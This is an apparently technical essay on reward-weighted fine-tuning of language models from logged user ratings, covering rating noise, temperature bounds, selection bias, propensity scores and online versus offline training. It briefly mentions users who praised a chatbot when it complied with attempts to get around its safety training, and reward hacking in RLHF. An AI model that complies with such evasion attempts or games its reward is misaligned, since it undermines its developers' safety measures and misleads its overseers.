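A user who gives an answer 4 stars on Monday might give the same answer 3 stars on Friday. With exponential weights at λ = 1, the Monday record would count 2.7 times as much as the Friday one.

Random rating errors come from raters' moods and lapses of attention. They raise ratings as often as they lower them, so they average out over many ratings. Systematic errors push the ratings of certain responses in the same direction every time, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

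### Random noise and systematic error

Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, describe a rating as

r̂ = r* + ξ

where r* is the average rating the user would give if asked many times, and ξ is an error that averages zero. The causes they list include changing tastes, personal circumstances, inconsistent rating habits and social influence.

One can measure this noise by asking people to rate the same thing repeatedly. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had 67 people rate five film and television trailers five times each on a five-star scale. In about a third of the 335 person-trailer pairs, the person gave the same rating all five times. In the other 213, the ratings had a typical standard deviation of 0.73 stars. Counting the constant pairs as noise-free lowers this to about 0.58. The noise was small for most pairs and large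 for a few.

Systematic errors are harder to measure, because asking the same question again produces the same error. *Less Can Be More* (2023) describes one such error, which is that people use the rating scale differently. Some give 5 stars to anything they enjoy, while others give 3. Another error comes from who chooses to rate. Suppose 100 people read an answer that 10 of them would give 5 stars and 90 would give 1. If all 10 who liked it rate it but only five of the others do, the logged ratings average 3.7, while the average over all readers is 1.4. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the heart reactions at Meta described earlier cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing. Weighting by hearts would favour those topics as well as good answers.

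A third source of noise is position on the page, since people click on titles near the top partly because they see them first. Chidambaram and colleagues mention position bias as an example of noisy feedback, but then assume that errors are independent and average zero. A title that always appears at the top gets extra clicks every time, which violates this assumption. If the top position adds half a star to the reward, every record from that position gets 1.6 times its proper weight at λ = 1 and 2.7 times at λ = 0.5.

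### Two limits on the damage from random noise

Chidambaram and colleagues prove two theorems about exponential weights. Both assume that each output has one observed reward in a given context, and that the errors in these rewards are independent, have mean zero and are σ-sub-Gaussian. Sub-Gaussian means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This σ can be larger than the errors' own standard deviation but never smaller. The theorems also assume that training reaches the ideal policy exactly.

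If |A| is the number of possible outputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true reward of the trained policy ≥ true reward of the logging policy − 2σ√(2 log(2|A|/δ))

The proof starts with a limit ε that every error stays within, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that a particular error exceeds t in size is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Adding these chances over all |A| outputs and setting the total to δ gives ε = σ√(2 log(2|A|/δ)). The loss is then at most 2ε, by the argument given earlier for a reward model's errors on logged responses. The same argument covers any bounded error, so a systematic error of up to b stars would raise this bound by at most 2b.

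For MovieLens 1M, which has 3,706 films, the theorem bounds the loss at about 9.8σ when δ = 0.05. No policy can lose more than 4 stars on a scale from 1 to 5, so the bound is informative only if σ is below about 0.41. The noise in Jasberg and Sizov's experiment was higher. At σ = 0.58, the bound is 5.7 stars.

Chidambaram and colleagues correctly emphasise that the loss grows slowly with the size of the catalogue. The limit rises only from 9.8σ for MovieLens 1M to 11.7σ for Amazon Books, which has 188 times as many items. But the limit is already too high for a small catalogue with realistic noise. It also applies to only one user history at a time. A guarantee that covered one history from each of the 6,040 MovieLens 1M users at once would raise the limit to 12.8σ. A language model that writes 400-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has so many possible outputs that the limit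 is 192σ.

The other theorem brings in the temperature. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true reward of the trained policy ≥ true reward of the logging policy − R_max(exp(2ε/λ) − 1)

The proof compares the trained policy with the one that error-free ratings would have produced. An error of at most ε multiplies an output's weight by a factor between exp(−ε/λ) and exp(ε/λ). The normaliser changes by no more than the same factor, so no output's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of exp(2ε/λ). This limits how far noise can lower the policy's reward. Error-free ratings would have produced a policy at least as good as the logging policy, so the trained policy's reward can fall below the logging policy's by no more than this limit.

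A high temperature makes the possible loss small. To keep it below a tolerance τ, it is enough to choose

λ ≥ 2ε / log(1 + τ/R_max)

Suppose the noise is fairly low (σ = 0.2), the highest reward is 5, and the company will tolerate a loss of half a star. With 3,706 items, the formula gives a temperature of about 20, while the best temperatures in the experiments were between 0.5 and 1. At λ = 20, a 5-star record gets only 1.2 times the weight of a 1-star record, and training on the four-response example would raise the mean reward from 2.75 to just 2.79.

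Two refinements together lower the required temperature to about 9, which is still too high. The first measures rewards from the bottom of the scale, which reduces R_max from 5 to 4, and the second halves the possible loss through a more careful version of the last step in the proof. Also, the published temperature-dependent limit is stricter than the fixed one only when λ is above R_max. At λ = 1, with the same noise, it allows a loss of 30 stars, while the fixed limit allows about 2. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that their minimum temperature can be much too high and recommend choosing λ by testing on held-out data.

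Both theorems limit how much worse the trained policy can be than the logging policy, but neither guarantees an improvement. Ordinary SFT, which ignores the ratings and copies the logging policy, would meet both guarantees with no drop in performance. Evidence that weighting improves a model therefore has to come from experiments.

### Exponential weights favour noisy responses

In practice, a common response gets many ratings, each with its own error, and the training loss adds up their weights. This creates a bias that the theorems leave out. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average weight of a response with true reward r is

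E[exp((r + ξ)/λ)] = exp(r/λ + σ²/(2λ²))

Noise has the same effect on this weight as adding a bonus of σ²/(2λ) to the reward r. The bonus arises because an error of +1 adds more to an exponential weight than an error of −1 takes away. The table compares two equally good responses, one with consistent ratings (σ = 0.3) and one with erratic ratings (σ = 1).

| λ | Bonus for consistent ratings | Bonus for erratic ratings | Weight of erratic response relative to consistent one |
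|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 6.2 |

The 5-star maximum limits the bonus, but the bonus can still be large. Suppose half of readers give an answer 5 stars and the other half give it 1, for reasons that the prompt doesn't reveal. The answer's average rating is 3, but at λ = 1 its average weight is 75.6, the same as if everyone had rated it 4.3. It therefore gets more weight per record than an answer that everyone rated 4.

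*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes objectives of this kind as risk-seeking because they emphasise the highest rewards in the distribution. This can speed up learning when an agent can repeat a promising action to find out whether its high reward was luck, but an agent trained offline can't do that during training.

If every response is equally noisy, the bonus is the same for all of them and cancels when the weights are normalised. But the training loss leaves out the normaliser, so differences in noise between users still matter. Erratic ratings don't change which response is best for a user, but at λ = 0.5 they give that user's records about six times the weight of a consistent user's. The few users with the noisiest ratings could have the most influence on a shared model.

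A company that knew how noisy each user was could subtract σ²/(2λ) from that user's rewards before computing the weights. Said and Bellogín suggest identifying erratic users, without asking anyone to rate things twice, by measuring how much a user's ratings vary among items that share a feature, such as genre. They find that this variation correlates with the noise in repeated ratings on Moviepilot, a film recommendation site.

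Linear weights don't have this bias. In the algorithm of Mukherjee and colleagues, the reward multiplies the gradient. If the noise ξ has zero mean, the average of r + ξ is r, so the expected update is unchanged, though individual updates vary more.

If a 4-star answer gets 5 stars by mistake, its linear weight rises by a factor of 1.25, while its exponential weight rises by a factor of 2.7 at temperature λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.5. Exponential weights are less sensitive to this mistake only at temperatures above about 4.5. This counts against the statement by Chidambaram and colleagues that linear weighting "is not robust to noisy observed rewards", which they don't test by adding noise to the ratings. Developers can respond to noise by raising λ to make the weights flatter, but at the temperatures that worked best, linear weights were more robust.

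Filtering introduces its own bias, because noisier ratings make a response that deserves to fall below the threshold more likely to pass. If a response deserves 3 stars and the threshold is 4, normally distributed noise with σ = 0.5 lifts about 2% of its ratings over the threshold, and noise with σ = 1 lifts about 16%.

### Why low temperatures hurt

Chidambaram and colleagues tried a range of temperatures λ on their three public datasets. On all five ranking metrics, performance peaked at λ of about 0.5 to 1 and declined on both sides. The pattern was the same whether they used each run's best epoch or its last, so the choice of stopping point doesn't explain it.

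The decline at high temperatures occurs because the weights become nearly equal and the model goes back to imitating the log. Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the decline at low temperatures to noise, as their temperature-dependent theorem would suggest. But the theorem only limits how large the loss can be, and doesn't predict that one will occur. Near the peak, the limit is so loose that almost any result would be consistent with it.

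Low temperatures would cause trouble even if every rating were correct. In the four-response example, which has no noise, the effective sample size falls from 378 to 112 when λ drops from 1 to 0.5. Leaving out the normaliser also does more harm at low temperatures, because generous raters then dominate the training. Both effects could produce the left side of the inverted U.

In a large log, normally distributed noise also divides the effective sample size by exp(σ²/λ²). For σ = 0.7, this is a factor of 1.6 at λ = 1 and 7.1 at λ = 0.5. The reduction is somewhat smaller when ratings have a maximum.

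MovieLens 20M has about 20 times as many ratings as MovieLens 1M and nearly three times as many per film. If a shortage of examples were the main problem, performance should peak at a lower temperature on the larger dataset, but it peaked in roughly the same range on both. This is weak evidence for noise or the missing normaliser as the explanation, as the peaks are only approximate.

A direct test would be to add artificial noise to the ratings and repeat the sweep. If noise causes the decline, the best temperature should rise as more noise is added. To measure how much of the decline comes from having fewer examples, one could train ordinary SFT models on random subsets that match the effective sample size at each temperature.

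### When ratings contain almost no information

An early attempt to learn from logged star ratings failed because the ratings had little to do with translation quality. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used about 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, that eBay shoppers gave to 69,412 product titles machine-translated from English into Spanish.

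Half of the titles averaged 5 stars from shoppers. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 titles, their ratings didn't correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). One translation got 1 star from shoppers and an average of 4.7 from the experts. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase experience. The experts didn't agree well with one another either, so the task itself was difficult.

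The table shows how well models translated after training on these data. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The "mixed" method trains the model to imitate the logged translations and also rewards it for new translations that resemble them.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Logged translations weighted by star ratings | 28.2 |
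| The same, with randomised ratings | 28.2 |
| Imitation of all logged translations | 32.0 |
| Mixed method, all logged translations | 34.5 |
| Mixed method, 5-star translations only | 34.4 |
| Mixed method, random subset of the same size | 34.2 |

The weighted method here is related to reward-weighted SFT and raises a translation's probability compared with others in the same batch. It did exactly as well with random ratings as with real ones. Training on only the 5-star translations raised BLEU by 6 points over the starting model, but training on a random subset did about as well. This last comparison isn't decisive, because 55% of the random subset also had 5 stars.

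The starting model had never seen product titles, and most of the improvement came from imitating a system that had. The chat company could make the same mistake, because a new model trained on its weighted log may improve even if the ratings contribute nothing. To measure their contribution, the company could repeat the training with the ratings shuffled among the records.

Search data from eBay worked better than the star ratings. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using words from the search in its translation of that title. The share of search words found in the translated titles rose from 46% for the starting model to 68%, compared with 63% for the mixed method without this reward. Shoppers search for what they want to find, so their search terms are a more reliable guide to good wording than a star rating.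 *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the eBay ratings as a case where noise may have prevented learning completely.

### What a reward model can average out

A reward model can reduce random noise because it learns from many ratings at once. If 25 similar answers each have one rating with a standard error of 0.7 stars, a model that predicts their average has a standard error of about 0.14 stars. The company could re-score its log with these predictions, as described earlier.

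With exponential weights, a reward model removes most of the extra weight that noisy ratings give an answer, because it averages the ratings before exponentiation. When each rating is exponentiated separately, the answer that half of readers rated 5 and half rated 1 has an average weight of 75.6. A reward model would predict about 3 stars for it, which gives a weight of 20.1.

Meta's heart predictor shows how well averaging can work. Meta trained it on a million examples and used it to score the responses of ten versions of its assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between a version's average score and the rate at which users gave it hearts in live tests was 0.95. But each average covers 10,000 responses, so the predictions for individual responses, which reward weighting would use, could be much less accurate.

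Averaging can't recover information that the ratings don't contain, and it keeps any systematic error they share. For example, a reward model trained on the eBay ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with held-out ratings, compared with 0.88 for a similar model trained on simulated scores. Training with the eBay reward model raised its predicted rewards, but BLEU stayed the same and a measure of translation errors got worse.

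*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), a companion study, compared direct training with using a reward model, this time with more careful ratings. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations of TED talks from German into English. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.23 between raters and 0.40 when the same student rated a translation twice. Another group of students compared pairs of translations, and agreement between them was 0.24.

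Standardising each student's ratings raised agreement to 0.28, which suggests that students disagreed partly because they used the rating scale differently. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent students raised it to 0.51. A company could do something similar with users who rate often, though probably not with those who have rated only one or two answers.

The researchers then trained translation models in two ways. One method used only the 800 logged translations and their rewards, while the other trained a reward model to score new translations. They ran each method with human ratings and also with clean scores calculated from reference translations. The starting model had a BLEU score of 27.0.

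| Source of rewards | Logged rewards only | Reward model scoring new translations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Human ratings | 27.5 | 28.1 |

Noise reduction doesn't seem to explain the reward model's larger gain. Replacing the human ratings with clean scores made no difference to direct training. The ratings were already fairly clean because the researchers had standardised and averaged them across students. With only 800 examples, the reward model probably helped mainly by scoring more translations. It had also learned from 90,000 other translations scored against references, which direct training didn't use.

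The result is therefore a good argument for a reward model when the log is small. The chat company has ten million ratings but almost never two for the same prompt, and no experiment here tests that combination of many examples and much noisier individual scores.

### Feedback in chatbot conversations

Most chatbot users never press a rating button, but they often react in their next message by saying "great job" or rephrasing a question the assistant misunderstood. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such reactions in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

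Turning messages into rewards also adds errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and it was right only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. The positive messages were also systematically biased. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were lower in quality. Many came from people who were trying to get around the model's safety training and praised the model when it complied.

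Liu and colleagues trained two models on these positive and negative labels with KTO. Vicuna-7B barely changed on MT-Bench, a test with short questions. On the harder WildBench, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B improved, especially with WildChat data, where its WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 11.7. But Mistral started from such low scores that training on almost any reasonable conversations might have helped. As in the eBay experiment, a run with shuffled labels could have tested this.

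Using the content of users' feedback, not just whether they were pleased, also gave mixed results. A stronger model rewrote the responses that users had complained about, and the smaller models trained on the rewrites. Vicuna did better on MT-Bench but worse on WildBench when trained on rewrites informed by the complaints than when trained on the stronger model's from-scratch answers to the original questions.

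Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such results underestimate user feedback because the judges are unreliable. They inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's comment. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the comment and 43% without it. A larger model fixed 96% with the comment and 86% without it.

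In 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of user complaints the larger model resolved from 70% to 89%, and the small model's share from 26% to 53%. When only the response written with feedback resolved the complaint, a language model judge preferred that response just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues relied on GPT-4 as a judge, so their tests may have missed some real improvements.

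The evidence from real conversations is weaker than that from inserted errors. Another language model labeled whether each complaint had been resolved, and its labels agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It also evaluated responses against feedback that had been available for only one of the two versions. The experiments tested revisions of individual answers, so they don't show that training on the feedback improves a model.

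Before running the tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. It judged that only 48% would. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The complaint is genuine, but a low reward for the original recipe would teach the model being trained to avoid an answer that suits most people who ask.

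Written feedback at least gives developers a chance to notice this. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) derives its training signal from the user's next message, and in its examples the signal is close to zero when that message is unrelated to the response. The chat company can't screen its star ratings this way, because they come with no explanation.

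## What the logged data must contain, and what offline training cannot reach

Even if every rating were accurate, the chat company's log would hold no rating for an answer that its assistant never gave.

Reward-weighted SFT needs only a context, an output and a single numerical reward in each record. It does not require a second response to the same prompt or a propensity score.

The log must contain outputs with different rewards for similar contexts, because equal weights turn the method back into ordinary SFT. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, built a fixed dataset for a mathematics model by having their model answer each of 6,068 hard questions eight times. They discarded every question on which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Together with a length limit on correct answers, this removed 38% of the data.

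The log must also contain good outputs. The ideal reward-weighted policy only redistributes probability among logged outputs, so its average reward can't exceed the highest reward in the log.

### When the best answer is rare or missing

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a standard one that users always rate 3 stars and a better one that they always rate 5. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the better answer, depending on how often the old system gave it.

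| Share in the log | Linear weights | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| 10% | 16% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |

If the old system never gave the better answer, no weighting rule can recover it, because there is no record to weight. A low temperature can turn a rare answer into the usual one, but only on the basis of a few ratings. If the better answer makes up 1% of 1,000 records of this question, it appears about ten times, so at λ = 0.25 the new policy would put 97% of its probability on an answer with about ten ratings. With only 100 records, there is a 37% chance that the better answer doesn't appear at all.

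These figures describe the ideal policy for a single prompt. A language model can do better if the log contains the same kind of answer to similar prompts. The chat company has to rely on this because almost every prompt in its log has only one response. But training can also make a model worse. If a newer model already gives the better answer 30% of the time and the log contains only the standard one, training will make the model give the better answer less often.

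If the company can collect new data, it might have to choose between good outputs and varied ones. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied this choice with simulated robots in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*. They collected data from expert policies and added different amounts of random noise to the experts' actions. Although the noise made individual actions worse, noisier data generally produced better policies because it covered more of the situations the robots would later get into. A chatbot faces a similar problem in long conversations, where its own mistakes can lead to exchanges that the log doesn't contain. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT as especially vulnerable to this kind of mismatch.

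### Selection bias

The log contains ratings only for the outputs that the old system showed. Reward-weighted SFT can be used without propensity scores, but the bias from how the old system selected those outputs remains.

Suppose half the company's users are students and half are professionals, and the log doesn't record which is which. Students rate worked explanations 5 and short answers 3. Professionals rate explanations 2 and short answers 4. The old system had access to account details and gave explanations to 90% of students and 10% of professionals.

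Explanations average 4.7 stars in the log and short answers 3.9, so reward weighting favours explanations. Yet the average rating would be 3.5 whether the assistant gave everyone explanations or gave everyone short answers. Explanations score higher in the log only because the old system showed them mostly to people who like them.

The new model doesn't receive the account details, so it will average 3.5 stars whatever mixture of responses it gives, while the old system averaged 4.3. The guarantee that reward weighting does at least as well as the logging policy assumes that both policies receive the same context, which isn't true here. The company should therefore check that each stored context includes everything its old systems used to choose a response.

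Inverse propensity scoring corrects the comparison by dividing each reward by its propensity score. Suppose 100 conversations include 45 students and 5 professionals who got explanations. The estimate for giving everyone explanations is

(45 × 5/0.9 + 5 × 2/0.1) / 100 = (250 + 100) / 100 = 3.5

The five professionals count as many more than five people because the old system so rarely gave people like them an explanation. The calculation uses only the stored probabilities and ratings, so it works even though the log doesn't say who was a professional.

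Propensity scores would be useful even if the new model had all the information the old system had. Without them, the target policy is still weighted towards the outputs the old system gave most often, so although it improves on the old system, it is not the best policy identifiable from the data.

Which items appear in the log can also be informative. People using a recommender mostly choose things they expect to like, so items missing from a user's history tend to suit that user less well. Chidambaram and colleagues use this to argue against negative weights, which shift some probability from items the user chose to items they didn't. Staying close to the log is more reasonable when users chose much of what it contains than when an old chatbot chose all of it.

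### Why propensity scores are hard to use

Inverse propensity scoring gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off. In the four-response example, D has a propensity of 0.05 and a reward of 5. To estimate the value of always giving D from a log of 100 records, we add 5/0.05 = 100 for each copy of D and divide the total by 100, so the estimate in stars equals the number of times D appears. A log with three copies gives an estimate of 3 stars, and a log with eight gives 8 stars on a five-star scale. The average over many logs is the correct 5 stars, but the standard deviation is 2.2.

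A training algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records would fix this example, because D's estimate would be 5 whenever D appears in the records. But when ratings vary, the estimate still depends on very few of them.

Propensity ratios are much less stable for long outputs, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 400 tokens 2% more likely, the ratio for the response is about 2,800. An exponential weight on a five-star scale at λ = 1 stays between 2.7 and 148, however unusual the response is. Reward weighting therefore gives much steadier weights, but it biases the new policy towards the responses the old system tended to produce.

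Some offline methods use likelihood ratios anyway. PEAR, from *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), computes a ratio for each token and combines the ratios into weights, which it then stabilises. It assumes that developers know the policy that generated the data. The chat company may not know which policy generated last year's log, but it could start storing the probability of every response its current model writes. This would add almost no overhead and let the company use propensity scores later.

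Propensity scores cannot help with an answer that the old system never gave, because that answer's propensity is zero and the log contains no rating to divide by it.

### How a reward model stretches the labels

Reward-weighted SFT uses each rating only to weight the output that received it, whereas a reward model trained on the same ratings can score any number of new outputs.

It isn't obvious why this should help, because a reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond its training data, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward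 functions.

They then tested whether the two routes are equal in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both the offline and online versions used the DPO loss, so the results don't directly measure reward-weighted SFT. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o judged the results.

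Online training clearly outperformed offline training with the same number of training steps and the same settings. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. A second pass over the original pairs didn't explain the difference, so fresh responses to the same prompts helped.

Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the SFT dataset, generated responses to them and labelled these with the reward model. This nearly tripled the training data but barely changed the win rate. Being able to label unlimited prompts with a reward model may therefore matter less than being able to score several responses to the same prompt. This result comes from one task, though, and the original prompts may already have covered it well. Scoring new outputs did seem to help in the translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, where rated examples were scarce.

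Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging is often easier to learn than writing. A simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary even if the policy that writes one is complicated. Fitting the reward model first finds a simple rule, and the search then considers only policies that score well under it. In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. The separate reward model also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

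Reward-weighted SFT also skips the judging step, so it should have the same disadvantage on tasks of this kind. Nobody has run the corresponding test with scalar ratings. If individual ratings are very noisy, learning to judge may also be hard.

### Online and offline training compared

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, describes online training as predominant at the frontier of alignment work, including reasoning and agents. However, most controlled comparisons of online and offline training use DPO or similar methods as the offline method.

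The most informative study for reward weighting is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind. They used four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and relabelled all the data with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. For the offline method, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those labels. For the online method, they trained a second preference model on the same labels and used it to judge new responses.

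Most of the experiments used IPO, a relative of DPO. Although the offline runs were tuned more extensively, online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were better on all four datasets.

To test whether coverage was responsible, Tang and colleagues saved every response and label from the online runs and trained a new policy offline on the same data in shuffled order. With IPO, this made little difference except on the chat dataset. When the offline data instead came from the strong final policies of the online runs, the new policy improved only slightly on its starting point and stayed far below the policies that generated the data.

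Part of the problem may be that IPO, like DPO, can move probability away from the responses in its data. The probability of preferred responses fell during training, most of all in the offline runs. Reward-weighted SFT with positive weights should avoid this failure.

Tang and colleagues also tested ordinary SFT on the better of two responses to a prompt, which is much closer to reward weighting. Online training still did better on most of the datasets shown, but offline training matched or slightly beat it on chat. This time, training offline on the shuffled online data performed about as well as online training. So for SFT on selected responses, offline training's shortfall seems to come mainly from what the data contain. This is encouraging for the chat company, but the shuffled data came from a series of improving policies, and the company's log contains no such data.

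Whether that difficulty matters depends on how likely the starting model is to produce good responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied this in small artificial problems and language-model tests. Offline supervised methods could work well when the starting model was already likely to produce the best responses. When those responses were unlikely, it helped to sample new ones during training, lower the probability of bad ones, or do both. Offline reward-weighted regression does neither. The two-answer table shows the same pattern at λ = 1, where an answer with a 10% share becomes common after one round but one with a 0.1% share remains rare.

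### What weighting leaves unused

Park and colleagues compared two ways of using a learned value function in offline training. Advantage-weighted regression gave logged actions exponential weights. DDPG+BC adjusted the policy's own actions in the direction the value function predicted would be better, with a penalty for moving away from the data. They ran each combination of method, data size and task with eight random seeds.

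DDPG+BC scored higher than weighted cloning in 13 of 16 settings, and Park and colleagues recommend never using weighted cloning when DDPG+BC is available. The difference was largest on data from exploratory policies, which had tried many behaviors but performed few of them well. On one simulated walking task, DDPG+BC scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99. Weighted cloning can only imitate the better logged actions or average between them, but DDPG+BC can move beyond them toward actions with higher estimated value.

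This result is evidence about how to use a good learned predictor, not about whether to train one. DDPG+BC relies on the predictor being right about actions outside the data, and that kind of extrapolation leads to reward hacking in RLHF. It also makes small adjustments to continuous movements, which have no direct equivalent in text. The result is most relevant to a company whose log is large and varied but mostly mediocre.

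### Results from 2026

Two experiments from 2026 used rewards based on known correct answers, so neither depended on a model of human preferences. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that knew the answers. The offline version generated dialogues once and applied SFT to the successful ones, which is reward weighting with weights of 0 and 1. The online version used GRPO with eight new dialogues per problem. They also trained models to solve the same problems without a teacher.

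The table shows accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems. In the "gradual" version, the user reveals the problem one piece at a time.

| Training | Full problem | Gradual problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| SFT, no dialogue | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| GRPO, no dialogue | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| SFT on successful dialogues | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| GRPO with dialogues | 94.1% | 69.9% |

On gradual problems, one offline round achieved about 60% of the improvement from online training, though the 95% confidence intervals for the two results overlap slightly. Offline training on dialogues also beat online training without them, so including dialogues mattered more here than training online. On harder problems like those in the training set, Cook and colleagues report a much larger advantage for online training.

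Lu and colleagues argue that offline training can replace GRPO for reasoning. They took a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it on about 30,000 of its own answers, with a reward of +1 for correct ones and −1 for wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so the larger gain is about one and a half problems, although the model attempted each problem 32 times.

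Lu and colleagues multiply the reward by an average of the token probabilities, whereas reward-weighted SFT multiplies it by the log-probability. The push against a wrong answer therefore weakens as the answer becomes less likely, which may explain why training remained stable with about half the rewards negative. Their experiment shows that training on a fixed dataset can improve a strong reasoning model, but they didn't train the same model with GRPO, so it can't show that offline training matches GRPO. They accept that an offline method is limited by the best examples in its data and recommend it for models that are already strong.

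### One reward for many steps

A user may rate a conversation once after ten turns. As Mukherjee and colleagues note, reward-weighted SFT then gives every turn equal credit, including any that nearly ruined the conversation.

With enough data, equal credit does limited harm. If the greeting has no effect on ratings, friendly and formal greetings will end up with the same average weight. But this can take a lot of data. Suppose each turn independently adds 0 or 1 to the final reward, with equal probability. If the company knew each turn's contribution and used it as that turn's reward, the effective sample size at λ = 1 would be 82% of the log. If it used the total reward for every turn instead, the effective sample size would fall to 14% for ten-turn conversations. For 50-turn conversations, a handful of records would dominate a log of 10,000.

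Raising λ to 2.5 would bring the 50-turn figure back to about 15%. But a good turn would then count only 1.5 times as much as a bad one, compared with 2.7 times at λ = 1.

Dividing the reward among the steps that earned it is called credit assignment. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model for this. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the history of a user's session on a video app, along with a measure of how much the user returned afterwards. It chose up to five videos that had plausibly contributed to the user's return and scored their importance. The researchers then split the observed reward in proportion to those scores. A mistaken explanation can credit the wrong video, but it can't change the total reward, so it does less damage than a reward model's mistakenly high score.

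Corcoll and colleagues converted the redistributed rewards into exponential weights and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 700 sessions. The best of six prompts raised AUC by 1.99 percentage points over unweighted SFT. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random video the user engaged with above a random one the user skipped. The same prompt had almost no effect on NDCG@10. An earlier credit-assignment method, LaRe, improved the ranking measures more.

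The experiment doesn't settle the main question for reward-weighted SFT. Its "uniform" baseline gives every example a weight of 1, but the natural comparison would give every step in a session an equal share of the reward. The model also learned to predict "like" or "skip" for each video, so a heavily weighted example could teach it to predict a skip, whereas in reward-weighted SFT a heavy weight always makes the logged output more likely.

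Corcoll and colleagues tested sharing the reward equally in a simulation of film recommendations, but with PPO. Redistributing the reward by explanation worked better than equal shares. The advantage disappeared when they hid the film titles from the language model, which suggests that it depended largely on the model's background knowledge of films.

### Computing and engineering costs

Reward-weighted SFT trains one network on text that already exists. PPO normally also uses a reward model, a value network and a frozen reference model. GRPO needs no value network, but with groups of eight, each pass over the prompts requires generating, scoring and training on eight responses per prompt.

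Generating responses is often the slowest part, because a model produces a response token by token but can process an existing one in parallel. Lu and colleagues also point to the overhead of coordinating machines in online training. The machines that generate text need the latest model after each update, and some may sit idle while others finish long answers. Offline, each machine can work through its share of the prompts independently. Small numerical differences between the generation and training software can also destabilise online training.

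Offline training also reduces the compute needed for experiments. The chat company could try five temperatures with five training runs on the same log, whereas changing a setting in PPO or GRPO means generating the responses again. The company could also use its existing SFT software with one extra multiplication in the loss.

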